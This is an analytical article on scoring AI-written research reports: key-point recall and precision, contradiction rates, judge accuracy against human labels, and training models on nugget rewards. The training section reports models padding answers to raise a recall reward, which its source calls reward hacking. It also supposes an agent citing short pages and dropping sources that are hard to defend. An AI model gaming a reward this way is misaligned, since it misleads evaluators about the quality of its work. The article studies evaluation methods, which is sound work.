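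Chaganti found a similar effect when checking reports against their sources. He gave a small model either the papers that human authors had cited on a question or papers that a search had returned. When the model saw 400 characters of each paper, the sources supported 45 percent of its cited claims with the search results but only 37 percent with the human-cited papers. However, it cited 62.5 percent of the relevant papers when given the human-cited ones and only 40 percent when given the search results. Chaganti therefore multiplies the two figures to get what he calls trustworthy coverage, which was higher with the human-cited papers (0.225) than with the search results (0.179).

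In Wan and colleagues' results on English tasks, the four models with fewer than five references per report had an average KSR of 67 percent, and the four with about 20 or more averaged 76 percent. On Chinese tasks the two groups were almost level, so the results do not show that citing few sources raises a model's KSR. Models with nearly equal KSRs can still differ greatly in how much supported content they produce. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both have an English KSR of about 77 or 78 percent, but GPT-4.1 has about four references per report and o4-mini has about 30. If the inferred counts are right, GPT-4.1 has 28 supported facts and o4-mini has 71.

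An evaluator could avoid the problem by using two lists. For coverage, the judge would check every report on a question against the same list, perhaps drawn from all the pages any of the systems cited. For faithfulness, the judge would look for contradictions only with the pages the report itself cites, because an agent can't misrepresent a page it never used. Publishing the number of supported points next to the rate would be a simpler improvement.

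### Length and key point precision

With a fixed list of key points, the easiest way to raise recall is to write more. Qi and colleagues plotted KPR against answer length for five models and found that KPR rose almost in proportion to length for some of them. Qwen2 72B was an exception, so length alone is not enough to raise KPR. The plot doesn't prove that extra length caused the higher scores, since questions that call for long answers may differ in other ways. KPR has no length penalty, although Voorhees had already found that nugget recall needs one.

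Length has a less predictable effect under KAE, because longer reports often cite more pages and so are checked against longer lists of key points. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than 50 times as many tokens per English task as GPT-4.1, but their KSRs differ by less than one point. An agent could still raise its score by quoting its cited pages at length.

To offset the advantage of long answers, Qi and colleagues added key point precision. Recall starts from the key points in the documents, while precision starts from those in the answer:

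precision = key points in the answer that are also in the documents / all key points in the answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Qi and colleagues calculated all three for two models on their 280 questions.

| Model | Precision | Recall (KPR) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.579 | 0.379 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.337 | 0.434 | 0.354 |

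GPT-4o leads by 14.5 points on recall but by only 2.5 on F1, which also counts precision. Its answers were about 13 percent longer. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would give 0.415 and 0.379. These are higher than the scores in the table, probably because Qi and colleagues calculated F1 for each question before averaging, which generally produces a lower figure.

For both models, only about a third of the key points in the answers came from the documents. Qi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower precision to its tendency to add information from its training. Such additions may be true and useful, so low precision does not prove that an answer is wrong. It is still a warning sign in a research report, because readers expect the sources to support its claims. Citation precision and recall test this support more directly by checking each claim against the page cited for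 it.

Precision can also penalise good analysis. If a report compares two studies and draws a conclusion found in neither, the evaluator may count that conclusion as a key point missing from the documents. The report would then have scored better by summarising the studies one after the other. F1 doesn't separate contradictions from omissions either, so it can't replace the contradiction rate in a test of faithfulness.

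### Scores from 2026

The systems in both result tables date from 2025, but more recent benchmarks still find large gaps in coverage. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested 16 research agents, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Among three dedicated deep-research systems, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.5 out of 100 for overall coverage, Perplexity's 46.1 and Qwen's 35.2. All three scored higher for depth than for breadth. Perplexity's, for example, scored 54.1 for depth and 40.0 for breadth.

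Perplexity's coverage scores of 72.5 percent in Ning and colleagues' test and 46.1 percent in this one are not directly comparable, because the two benchmarks use different questions and different judges. Changing the judge alone can shift scores substantially. When Qi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B as the judge, the KPR of Phi-3-mini rose from 43.4 to 55.9 percent, but only Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo swapped places in the ranking. Rankings within one benchmark are therefore safer to quote than scores.

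A report's score also depends on how partial matches are counted. *DR³-Eval* (2026) gives each point 1, 0.5 or 0. It instructs the judge, when uncertain, to give full credit if the report covers more than half of the core meaning, and half credit for a weak connection or shared keywords. The prompt includes an explicit preference for false positives over false negatives. Suppose a report fully covers four of ten points, covers most of three others and shares a few keywords with two more. It would score 40 percent if only full matches counted, and 55 percent if the three mostly covered points also got half credit. Under the lenient rule, it could score 80 percent.

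The number of key points also limits how finely a score can distinguish between reports. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests automatically written scientific surveys, has a model extract exactly ten key points from a survey by human experts. Every system is scored against the same list, and the fixed length makes the model select the most important points. But each key point counts for ten percentage points, so a single wrong label can change a report's score from 60 to 70 percent.

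Broad ratings have the opposite problem, because strong systems can cluster near the top of the scale. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a research system built on GPT-4.1 scored close to the maximum for depth and breadth on Ning and colleagues' benchmark. A judge can give a report full marks for breadth without noticing a missing fact that it would have caught with a list of key points.

### Training models on key-point scores

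A score that software can compute can also serve as a reward in training. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long answers from web pages, using a reward very similar to KPR. They took 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, and discarded the human answers. For each question, their software retrieved web pages, extracted nuggets from each page and merged them into a checklist. The model then wrote several answers, and training favoured those that covered more of the checklist than the others.

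To discourage padding, Wang and colleagues reduced the reward for answers longer than a set limit. If *l* is the length of the answer and *l*₀ is the limit, the reward for a longer answer is:

reward = (*s* / *M*) × exp(−*k* ((*l* − *l*₀) / *τ*)^*m*)

Here *τ*, *k* and *m* control how quickly the reward falls. Answers within the limit keep the full *s* / *M*. The table shows how changing parts of the method affects fact recall on LongFact, a separate test of long factual answers.

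| Training reward | Fact recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Nugget checklist with length penalty | 72.8 |
| Nugget checklist without length penalty | 56.2 |
| Overall score from a 32-billion-parameter model | 54.7 |
| Checklist made from whole pages, without extracting nuggets first | 37.0 |

The comparison with an overall score isolates the effect of the reward, because the training algorithm was the same. Credit for individual facts seems to have given the model a clearer signal than an overall score did. Extracting facts page by page also seems worthwhile, since skipping that step cut recall almost in half (last row).

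Without the length penalty, answers grew much longer while the reward hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model finds a way to score well without doing the task better. The label doesn't fit perfectly, since the extra text brought little reward, but the result does show that a reward based only on recall doesn't penalize extra length.

Training for coverage also made the answers more faithful. On RAGChecker, a benchmark whose scores were not used in training, faithfulness was 58.2 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers and 45.3 percent for a basic system without this training. The hallucination rate was 20.9 percent, compared with 27.8 and 37.0 percent for the other two. Much of the material was still unsupported, but the improvement is encouraging because the reward does not penalize contradictions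 or invented claims. Perhaps a model that learns to fill its answer with facts from the pages has less room for anything else.

In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research used nugget rewards to train a search agent. One of the agent's two training tasks was to write reports from a collection of about 27 million biomedical abstracts. The agent first explored the collection and wrote its own practice questions, each with an answer broken into nuggets. It then tried each question eight times. The researchers kept only questions on which some attempts passed a threshold and others failed, since the model learns little from questions it always passes or always fails. Another model removed questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

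The agent was trained from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air. After training, it scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 across six search tasks when it combined three parallel attempts, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 when it combined ten. It also improved on the four tasks it was not trained on. But the benchmark scores all six tasks by nuggets, so the results show that training on nuggets raises nugget scores, including on new kinds of questions. They are not evidence that the reports became more faithful, and Wang and colleagues' separate measurements are more useful for judging that.

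Other developers train on broader criteria. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores each finished report against rubrics, and those scores become the reward. Rubrics can cover qualities that key points leave out, such as the strength of an argument, but the resulting scores depend more on the judge's general impression.

Both nugget-based projects fixed the checklist before the model wrote the answer being scored. KSR would be a much riskier reward because the agent would control the checklist. It could learn to cite short pages, repeat everything in them and leave out any source that made its report harder to defend.

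## One published report scored key point by key point

Ning and colleagues print one complete example of their evaluation, with the question, the report, the key points, and a label and short explanation for each point. The question is "Why Have Used Car Prices Increased?", and GPT-Researcher wrote the report. Readers can therefore check the judge's labels against the report.

The report covers the US market in the spring of 2025. According to the report, used-car prices rose about 1 percent over the year to March, or $317 for a car between one and five years old. The main cause it gives is the new 25 percent tariff on imported cars, which makes new cars scarcer and more expensive and so sends more buyers to used ones. The second is the pandemic, which cut car production in 2020 and 2021 and left fewer lease returns and former rental cars to sell years later. Shorter sections cover interest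 rates, buyers' preferences and dealers' pricing.

The clicked pages for this question yielded 13 key points. The judge labelled six supported, seven omitted and none contradicted, so the report's KPR is 6/13, or 46 percent, and its KPC is 0/13. The KPR is below GPT-Researcher's average of 60.6 percent.

### Checking the labels

The table lists the 13 points in short form. The last column gives the results of a fresh reading of the printed report, with "partial" for points the report conveys only in part. For now, this reading ignores whether a passage concerns 2021 or 2025.

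| | Key point | Published label | Fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dealers closed during lockdowns, sold fewer new cars and took fewer used ones in part exchange. | Supported | Partial: fewer trade-ins, but no closed dealers |
| 2 | A chip shortage cut the supply of new cars and raised demand for used ones. | Supported | Supported, by combining two passages |
| 3 | People treated themselves to used cars or gave up leases for them. | Omitted | Partial: higher demand, but for other reasons |
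| 4 | Rental companies kept their old cars because they could not buy new ones. | Supported | Supported |
| 5 | New cars, whose prices normally cap used-car prices, are also getting dearer because they are scarce. | Supported | Partial: new cars are dearer, but because of tariffs |
| 6 | Prices will keep rising in the summer and may stabilise in the autumn. | Omitted | Partial: further rises, but nothing about seasons |
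| 7 | SUVs, diesels, sports cars and some other types rose most during lockdown. | Omitted | Partial: SUVs rose most, but not in lockdown |
| 8 | Cars under £6,000 should sell well. | Omitted | Omitted |
| 9 | A wider low-emission zone lowers the price of old diesels in London, while prices rise elsewhere. | Omitted | Omitted |
| 10 | The rise of online dealers helped to push prices up. | Supported | Omitted |
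| 11 | After forecourts opened on 12 April, demand surged while supply was 10.8 percent below 2019. | Omitted | Partial: low stock and high demand, but no reopening or figure |
| 12 | Closed factories and disrupted shipping were a chief cause of a 25 percent price rise in 2021. | Supported | Partial: closures and delays, but no price rise in 2021 |
| 13 | After cancelling trips in 2020, people wanted cars in record numbers in spring 2021. | Omitted | Omitted |

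The clearest mistake is the label for point 10. The report never mentions online dealers or online sales. It does cite a website called "Digital Dealer" three times for the shortage of lease returns and rental cars. That name may have misled the judge, but the published explanation ("Online dealers and market changes linked to price surges") mostly repeats the key point and doesn't identify a passage. BOK Financial's *Used but with that new car price tag* (2021) names a greater willingness to buy used cars online as one reason for higher prices. A sentence like that in the report would have justified the label. If the judge had been required to quote the report, it would have found no suitable passage.

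For point 5, the judge accepted a different cause for higher new-car prices. The cause in the key point is short supply, but in the published explanation the judge credits the report for its account of tariffs. The report does describe a shortage of new cars, but as a further result of the tariffs. It also omits that new-car prices normally set a ceiling for used-car prices, which made the situation in the key point unusual.

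Point 12 has a similar problem. The report mentions factory shutdowns and shipping delays, but it never states that used-car prices rose in 2021, let alone by 25 percent. The only "25%" in the text is the tariff. According to the explanation for point 1, the report links the pandemic to fewer trade-ins. The report lists fewer trade-ins as one reason dealers are short of stock, but it doesn't attribute them to the pandemic or mention that dealers had to close.

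The judge gave point 12 full credit despite a missing detail, but was much stricter about other incomplete matches. The report says that SUVs had the largest price increases, yet point 7 got no credit because the report didn't discuss vehicle types "in lockdown context". The report also predicts further price rises, as point 6 does, and describes dealers with too little stock and growing demand, as point 11 does. In explaining the labels for these two points, the judge cited only the missing details, such as the seasons and the April reopening.

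Point 3 is borderline. The report has a whole paragraph on rising demand for used cars, but attributes it to the price of new cars and tight household budgets. Under the definitions that Wan and colleagues give their judge, points 3, 6, 7 and 11 would not count as omitted, so "supports" would be the only possible label.

### How far the score moves

On the fresh reading, the report fully supports two points, partly supports seven and omits four. The score depends mostly on how much credit the partial matches receive.

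| Way of counting | Points credited | KPR |
|---|---|---|
| Published labels | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Published labels with point 10 corrected | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Strict: full matches only | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Half credit for partial matches | 5.5 of 13 | 42% |
| Lenient: full credit for partial matches | 9 of 13 | 69% |

The strict and lenient scores for the same report and list differ by 54 percentage points. Five of the seven systems that Ning and colleagues tested have average scores between those two scores. A consistently strict or lenient judge would lower or raise every system's score, so this doesn't make their ranking arbitrary. But "46 percent of the key points" means little without the rule for partial matches.

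Half credit, which the coverage prompt in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also gives for partly satisfying a criterion, produces almost the published score. The totals are close only because differences on individual points nearly cancel out. The half-credit count gives less credit than the published labels for four points (1, 5, 10 and 12) and more for four others (3, 6, 7 and 11). Comparing only the totals would hide the disagreement on these eight of the 13 points.

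### Key points from 2021, a report from 2025

The question doesn't specify a year, but GPT-Researcher titled its report "Why Have Used Car Prices Increased in 2025?" and drew mostly on articles from that year. The key points come from pages saved in 2022 and describe a different rise in prices.

Several of them can be dated quite precisely. The forecourts in point 11 opened on 12 April, the day most British dealerships reopened according to Argus Media's *UK new car sales rise in April as lockdown eases* (2021). Points 1 and 3 closely follow Brady's *Why are used car prices increasing?* (2021), which answers a motorist who asked in May 2021 why the Audi Q7 had become more expensive. That page was probably among those people clicked on, and it may be why point 7 names the Q7. Point 9 closely resembles an Autocar article about the Ultra Low Emission Zone, an area of London where drivers of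 older, more polluting cars pay a daily charge. The article appeared before the zone expanded in October 2021.

The two price rises also differed greatly in size. Auto Trader (2021), a British car-sales site, found that the average used-car price in April 2021 was 7.1 percent higher than a year earlier. In the United States, used-car prices rose by nearly 40 percent during 2021, according to official figures cited by Samilton (2021) for Michigan Public. GPT-Researcher was explaining a rise of about 1 percent. Even where the report and a key point agree, they may describe separate events. For example, the report gives a 3.5 percent rise in used SUV prices in 2025, while Autocar's *Health check* gives increases of close to 20 percent for desirable SUVs in 2021.

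Many of the omissions are therefore reasonable. An American who wants to know why prices rose in 2025 does not need to know when British forecourts reopened or what was forecast for the summer of 2021. Points 7, 8, 9 and 11 contain prices in pounds or refer to events in Britain. Without those four, the score from the published labels would be 6 out of 9, or 67 percent, instead of 46 percent. Correcting the label for online dealers as well would lower it to 5 out of 9, or 56 percent.

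Point 9 would have been a doubtful requirement even in 2021. A good report on the whole used-car market could easily have left out the contrast between London and the rest of the country, which in the Autocar article comes mainly from one dealer. The dealer said sellers in the London area were getting offers about 10 percent lower than elsewhere. On the day the zone expanded, Auto Trader's *Old diesels still rising in price despite imminent ULEZ charge* (2021) reported that the affected cars were still gaining value in Greater London too. Both accounts can be true, since prices in London can rise and still be lower than elsewhere.

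The case for mentioning the 2021 surge itself is stronger, because someone who asks why used cars have become expensive may be thinking of the past five years rather than the past twelve months. The report's introduction says that prices had fallen or stayed flat for two years, but not that they had jumped before that. Points 12 and 13 show this omission, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole list as out of date.

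The report could support some of the older points because some causes from 2021 still applied in 2025. The OCC, a US bank regulator, expected the 2020 fall in sales to rental companies to reduce the number of used cars for the next couple of years, and noted that those companies were having to keep their older vehicles. GPT-Researcher says the same shortage was still present in 2025, so it matches point 4.

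The difference in dates also makes the contradiction score less informative. A statement about prices in 2025 can hardly contradict one about 2021, and the report contains little about 2021. If the judge had ignored the dates, it might have wrongly marked point 5 as contradicted, because the report and the key point give different reasons for expensive new cars. Point 12 could also count against an accurate report. A report that correctly gave the official US increase for 2021 would conflict with the point's "25 percent", even if that number only came from earlier in the year or from another measure.

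The used-car question is probably an unusually bad case. When GPT-Researcher searched ClueWeb22 instead of the live web, its average KPR rose by only about four points. If outdated key points seriously affected most of the 1,000 questions, giving the agent pages of the right age would probably have raised the score more. An evaluator could reduce the problem by adding a date and country to such questions before agents answer them.

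### The same report checked against its citations

Ning and colleagues also ran a report-to-source check on the same report. The appendix shows six of 22 numbered claims, and the judge rated all six as fully supported. They include the $317 increase, credited to USA Today, and an estimate from CNBC that tariffs could add up to $6,000 to the price of an imported car.

These ratings are consistent with a KPR of 46 percent because the two checks cover almost entirely different facts. Five of the six claims concern tariffs or prices in 2025, which pages saved in 2022 could not contain. Tariffs are the report's main explanation, but they count toward its KPR only through the questionable label for point 5. If GPT-Researcher had invented the $6,000 estimate, its KPR would have been the same.

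The citation ratings need checking too. The sixth claim is that dealers offer flexible financing and personal service to keep customers, "indirectly supporting higher price points". GPT-Researcher had written that these services "may" support higher prices, so the extraction step turned a possibility into a fact. In its explanation, the judge confirmed only that dealers use the services to retain customers, and didn't address their effect on prices. "Partly supported" might have been a better rating. The appendix doesn't give the ratings for the other 16 claims, so these six can't be taken as representative of the whole report, though GPT-Researcher's average citation score was high.

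The example shows that a judge can credit a report with a fact that isn't in it, even in a case that researchers selected for publication. It can't show how often this happens, because one clear error in 13 labels is compatible with an error rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 36 percent, and even that range assumes the labels are a random sample. Another careful reader might also classify some of the seven partial matches differently.

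The example also doesn't show whether such errors affect the ranking of systems. Over 1,000 questions, mistakes like the one about online dealers should largely cancel out if they are equally common for every system, but not if the judge wrongly credits long reports more often because they contain more passages that could be mistaken for a match. To find out whether the errors affect the ranking, researchers would need to draw labels at random from many reports by different systems and have several people check each one against the text.

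## How far the automatic labels agree with people

Nobody reads most of the labels behind a key-point score, so the score's reliability depends on how closely the judge's labels match those a careful person would give. Researchers have tested this by having people check individual labels, by comparing scores with readers' preferences between reports, and by comparing the rankings of whole systems.

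Good results on one of these tests don't guarantee good results on the others. Scores can rank systems correctly even when many labels are wrong, but someone checking whether a particular report misstates its sources needs the individual labels to be right.

### Single labels

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 180 decisions about whether an answer entailed a key point. Two annotators checked the decisions and found 87 percent of them correct on average. The annotators' kappa (their agreement beyond chance) was 0.61. With 180 cases, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be between 81 and 91 percent. A judge that always replied "no" would be right only a little more than half the time, since GPT-4o found about 43 percent of the key points in the benchmark's answers.

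The cases included GPT-4o's verdict, which may have made annotators more likely to accept it. Qi and colleagues don't report how many errors were undeserved credits and how many were missed matches. Key point recall (KPR) would be 13 points too high if all the errors were undeserved credits, but about right if they were evenly split.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. In it, AI agents answered medical questions that Cochrane systematic reviews had already addressed. In one check, which closely resembles KPR, software splits the Cochrane review's conclusion into short facts, and a judge decides whether the agent's answer supports each one.

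To test the judge, two doctors labelled 119 of these facts, and a third settled their disagreements. Labelling took about six minutes per fact. The two doctors agreed on 83 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.66. The researchers set aside six facts as examples for prompts. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the final labels for 90 percent of the remaining 113.

We can work out the number of errors of each kind from the published precision, recall and accuracy. According to the doctors, the answers supported 45 of the 113 facts, or 40 percent. GPT-5.4 mini found 36 of those 45 and wrongly counted two of the other 68 as supported. It would have given the answers a coverage score of 34 percent, six points below the doctors' figure. Jung and colleagues tried three models with various settings, and some of the results were much further off.

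| Judge | Supported facts found (of 45) | Facts wrongly credited (of 68) | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' final labels | 45 | 0 | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 36 | 2 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 25 | 2 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended thinking | 28 | 7 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning, with examples | 38 | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning, with examples | 14 | 0 | 12% |

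Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning made 14 mistakes, three more than the best judge. It missed seven supported facts and wrongly credited seven others, so the errors cancelled out and its coverage score matches the doctors' exactly. With medium reasoning, the same model found fewer than a third of the supported facts. More reasoning generally made the judges stricter, perhaps because they found more small differences to object to. Choosing the most thorough setting on the assumption that it was the most accurate would have made the scores much worse.

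The 90 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Jung and colleagues compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the same small set of facts and reported the best, so luck must have raised the top score a little. The facts also come from only 13 answers. An error in interpreting one answer may produce wrong labels for several of its facts, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of facts.

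In one of their examples of errors, the judge and the doctors disagreed about an agent's claim that antibiotics do little to shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The Cochrane review found that antibiotics did not help people with colds get rid of their symptoms, and both doctors accepted this as support. The judge rejected it because the review used different terms for the illness and the outcome.

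In another case, the doctors disagreed with each other. The fact being checked was that extra rehabilitation on top of the usual programme may benefit people after a stroke. The agent's answer said that higher doses of therapy generally lead to better movement in the later phases of recovery. One doctor thought that was enough, but the other doctor and the judge did not, because the answer never mentioned adding therapy to a usual programme. Even a better model couldn't settle a case like this without a clearer rule about how closely the two statements have to match.

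Contradictions are harder to judge. In a separate check, Jung and colleagues asked whether the Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not support each fact in an agent's answer. The doctors agreed on only 69 percent of 129 facts, with a kappa of 0.52. GPT-5.4 mini matched the final labels for 83 percent of the facts in its test.

Only 19 of the 129 facts were contradictions, too few to measure how reliably a judge detects them. Even if a judge caught 17 of the 19, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 99 percent. The coverage check has no label for contradictions, and Qi and colleagues' test counted them as omissions. So neither study tests the label behind key point contradiction (KPC) or the Keypoint Conflict Rate (KCR), the two scores most closely tied to faithfulness.

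### Preferences between reports

Ning and colleagues tested whether readers prefer the reports that score well. For each of 210 queries, three people compared two reports from different systems and chose the better one on informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy. They didn't know which systems had written the reports, and they couldn't declare a tie. All seven annotators were co-authors of the paper, so they knew what the benchmark was meant to reward.

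The annotators agreed closely with one another, with an average kappa of 0.87. KPR agreed with their choices less well, at 0.72, which means that the report with the higher KPR was also the one people preferred in roughly 86 percent of cases. Every other score in the comparison did better:

| Automatic score | Kappa with human preference |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.89 |
| Citation precision | 0.86 |
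| Citation recall | 0.86 |
| Insightfulness | 0.84 |
| KPR | 0.72 |

These results show that KPR tracks something readers value. Ning and colleagues take them as validation of the whole protocol, but the results provide little evidence about KPR's labels, because nobody compared a report with its key points. A clearly written report with good coverage would score higher than others on almost any reasonable measure.

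The choice of systems also made the task easier. In the published scores, the seven systems range from Perplexity's long reports to Search-R1's very short answers. When people compare a full report with a few sentences, word count might predict their choice quite well. Three of the systems have citation scores at or near zero, so the high agreement for citations may partly reflect that readers disliked those systems for other reasons. A harder test would compare reports of similar length from systems of similar quality.

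The comparison leaves out KPC because too many pairs were tied, which is to be expected when contradictions are so rare. Suppose each report has 13 key points, as in the used-car example, and the judge marks 1.5 percent of key points as contradicted. In about two thirds of pairs, neither report would have any contradictions. The human study therefore provides no evidence for KPC, the only key-point score in the benchmark meant to detect misinformation.

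Wan and colleagues compared scores from Keypoint-Aligned Evaluation (KAE) with human ratings instead of choices between pairs. Three annotators rated each response, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They then measured how well KAE tracked the averages:

| Measure | What it compares | KAE against people |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | Positions in the two rankings | 0.84 |
| Pearson's *r* | The scores themselves, on a straight line | 0.79 |
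| Kendall's tau | The order of each pair of responses | 0.68 |

Rho, like tau, measures how closely two rankings agree. A tau of 0.68 means KAE and the annotators ranked about 84 percent of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

These are good results, but it is hard to know how far to trust them. Wan and colleagues describe the sample only as "a representative subset" of tasks and don't give its size. With 20 responses, a rho of 0.84 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.63 to 0.93, and with 200, from about 0.79 to 0.88. Wan and colleagues also don't report how well the three annotators agreed with one another.

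A more basic problem is that KAE produces three rates, and the paper doesn't state which rate or combination of rates the researchers compared with the human ratings. If it was the support rate, the result shows that people like reports that cover their sources well, but it doesn't test the conflict rate. The worked example of human agreement doesn't show which they used, because it concerns the benchmark's other measure, a checklist for overall quality.

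### Rankings of systems

The largest comparisons between automatic and human labels come from the retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, where systems search a fixed collection and write answers from what they find. For the 2024 track, NIST received 93 runs (each one system's answers to all the questions) for the full task and 53 for a version in which every system used the same search results. NIST assessors edited lists of nuggets drafted by a language model and labelled the answers by hand, while a second evaluation used language models for both steps.

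People and software agreed well when scoring whole runs. Li and colleagues cite a tau of 0.87 for the track, which means that the two put about 93 percent of pairs of runs in the same order. Agreement was much weaker on single questions. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) gives an average tau of 0.518 when runs are compared one question at a time, or about 76 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

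Pradeep and colleagues found closer agreement when they automated only the labelling and kept the nuggets that people had written or edited, so much of the disagreement comes from the lists of nuggets. In their example, the question is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. One automatic nugget was that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, while the edited list had separate nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. The sample answer said only that the rulers captured and supplied slaves, so it got credit for the general nugget but not for the three specific ones. The same answer therefore scores differently on the two lists, though both are defensible.

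They also found that language models seemed stricter than the NIST assessors in assigning nuggets. GPT-5.4 mini was stricter than the doctors too, but not every model is this strict. Llama 3 70B, the second judge Qi and colleagues tried, was more lenient than GPT-4o. It raised the KPR of all nine models by 8 to 13 points but hardly changed their order.

A short calculation shows why a strict or lenient judge can still rank systems well. If *p* is the share of key points that a system's reports really support, the judge's score will be:

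score = *p* × (share of supported points it finds) + (1 − *p*) × (share of unsupported points it wrongly credits)

In the health study, GPT-5.4 mini found 80 percent of the supported facts and wrongly marked about 3 percent of the unsupported ones as supported. At those rates, a system with a true coverage of 60 percent would score about 49, and one with 50 percent would score about 41. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to under eight, but the two systems are still ranked correctly.

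This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system. Suppose the better system writes in technical language, and the judge finds only 65 percent of the facts that system supports. Its score falls to about 40, below the weaker system's. Adding more questions wouldn't correct this, because the error always lowers the same system's score. A validation study can test for it by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

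High correlations can also come from the easier task of separating weak systems from strong ones. Li and colleagues describe an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which tau between manual and automatic assessment was 0.89 for 75 systems. When Clarke and Dietz removed the weakest systems step by step, tau fell to 0.51 for the top 20. Choosing between two good research agents requires a judge that is reliable among the top systems, where the evidence of reliability is weakest.

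Li and colleagues checked their own method for the same problem by keeping only the 12 runs that the participating teams had marked as their highest priority. Tau was 0.748, about the same as the 0.734 for all 59 runs. With nuggets from GINGER, the older system, tau fell from 0.640 for all runs to 0.545 for the 12. The result for their method is encouraging, but it is based on only 66 pairs of runs, and a team's preferred run isn't necessarily among the best in the track.

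Even the same software can give different results later. Li and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had compared an automatic judge with people, and got a tau of 0.63 instead of the 0.73 originally reported. After talking to the original researchers, Li and colleagues attributed the difference to randomness in the model's output and to newer, stricter versions of the judging software. A validation result therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and version, and an evaluator who changes any of them should check the labels again.

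The 2025 track, which received 51 runs for the full task and 25 for the version with fixed search results, also tested citation labels. Both NIST assessors and a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, judged whether the cited passages supported the answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the two sets of scores followed similar patterns and that the model gave "a stable approximation of human scoring". That supports using automatic report-to-source checks to compare systems. Among the nugget scores, the strict score for vital facts changed more than a broader coverage score when the organisers altered earlier steps of the evaluation. The broader score changed mainly when they altered how the nuggets were assigned to answers.

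### When the judge is also a contestant

In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the key points, judges the reports and is also one of the eight models evaluated. This could raise its own score. When extracting key points, it might select facts of the kind it tends to write about, and when judging, it might recognise its own phrasing more readily than another model's.

The results show no obvious bias towards Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares second place for support on English tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same developer, is sixth. On Chinese tasks, Flash has one of the higher conflict rates. Bias could still have added a few points to Flash's English score, and the benchmark has no second judge to check this. The TREC entries built with Llama showed that scores can be heavily inflated when the same model helps to write both the reports and the test.

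Qi and colleagues used a second judge, which makes their results more informative. GPT-4o was both the first judge and one of the models tested, and it led the next model by about 10 points. It still led by more than 8 points when Llama 3 70B was the judge, so self-preference may explain a small part of its lead but not why it came first. Two judges can still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

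The judge in the health study comes from OpenAI, and so does o3-deep-research, the agent with the highest overall score in the main comparison. The doctors' labels show that the judge is fairly accurate overall, but they cover too few answers to show whether it is equally accurate for each developer's agents.

### Why rare contradictions are hard to count

Support is common enough that moderate labeling errors have a limited effect on its average. Contradictions are rare, so even with a low false alarm rate, false contradictions can outnumber real ones.

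Suppose a set of reports has 10,000 key points, and the reports contradict 100 of them. If the judge catches 90 percent of the contradictions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 points, it will flag 90 real contradictions and 198 false ones. The published contradiction rate would be 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate of 1 percent, and only 31 percent of the flags would be right.

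| True contradiction rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |

False alarms also hide differences between systems. In the first two rows, one system contradicts its sources twice as often as the other, but their reported rates differ by only about a fifth. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. With a true rate of 1 percent, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

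The contradiction rates published in Ning and colleagues' benchmark, between 0.34 and 1.69 percent, limit how many false alarms their judge can have raised. If it had wrongly flagged 2 percent of points, no system could have scored below 2 percent. But even a much lower false-alarm rate would leave the true rates very uncertain. Perplexity's published rate is 1.12 percent. If the judge catches 90 percent of contradictions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of other points, the true rate is about 0.7 percent. If it wrongly flags 1 percent, the true rate is only about 0.13 percent, and nearly all the flags are mistakes. False alarms would distort Wan and colleagues' higher rates less, but those rates have a separate problem, which is that some key points contradict one another.

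False alarms distort the results more when a study counts reports with at least one contradiction, because a long report gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Jung and colleagues found that between 45 and 84 percent of the answers from each system in their main comparison contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. An answer can contain dozens of facts. If a judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of facts, each independently, about 45 percent of answers with 30 facts and no real contradictions would be flagged. Many of the contradictions in the study are surely real, since the researchers' analysis of failures found answers that reversed the effect of a treatment. But the true share of answers with a contradiction could be a good deal lower than reported.

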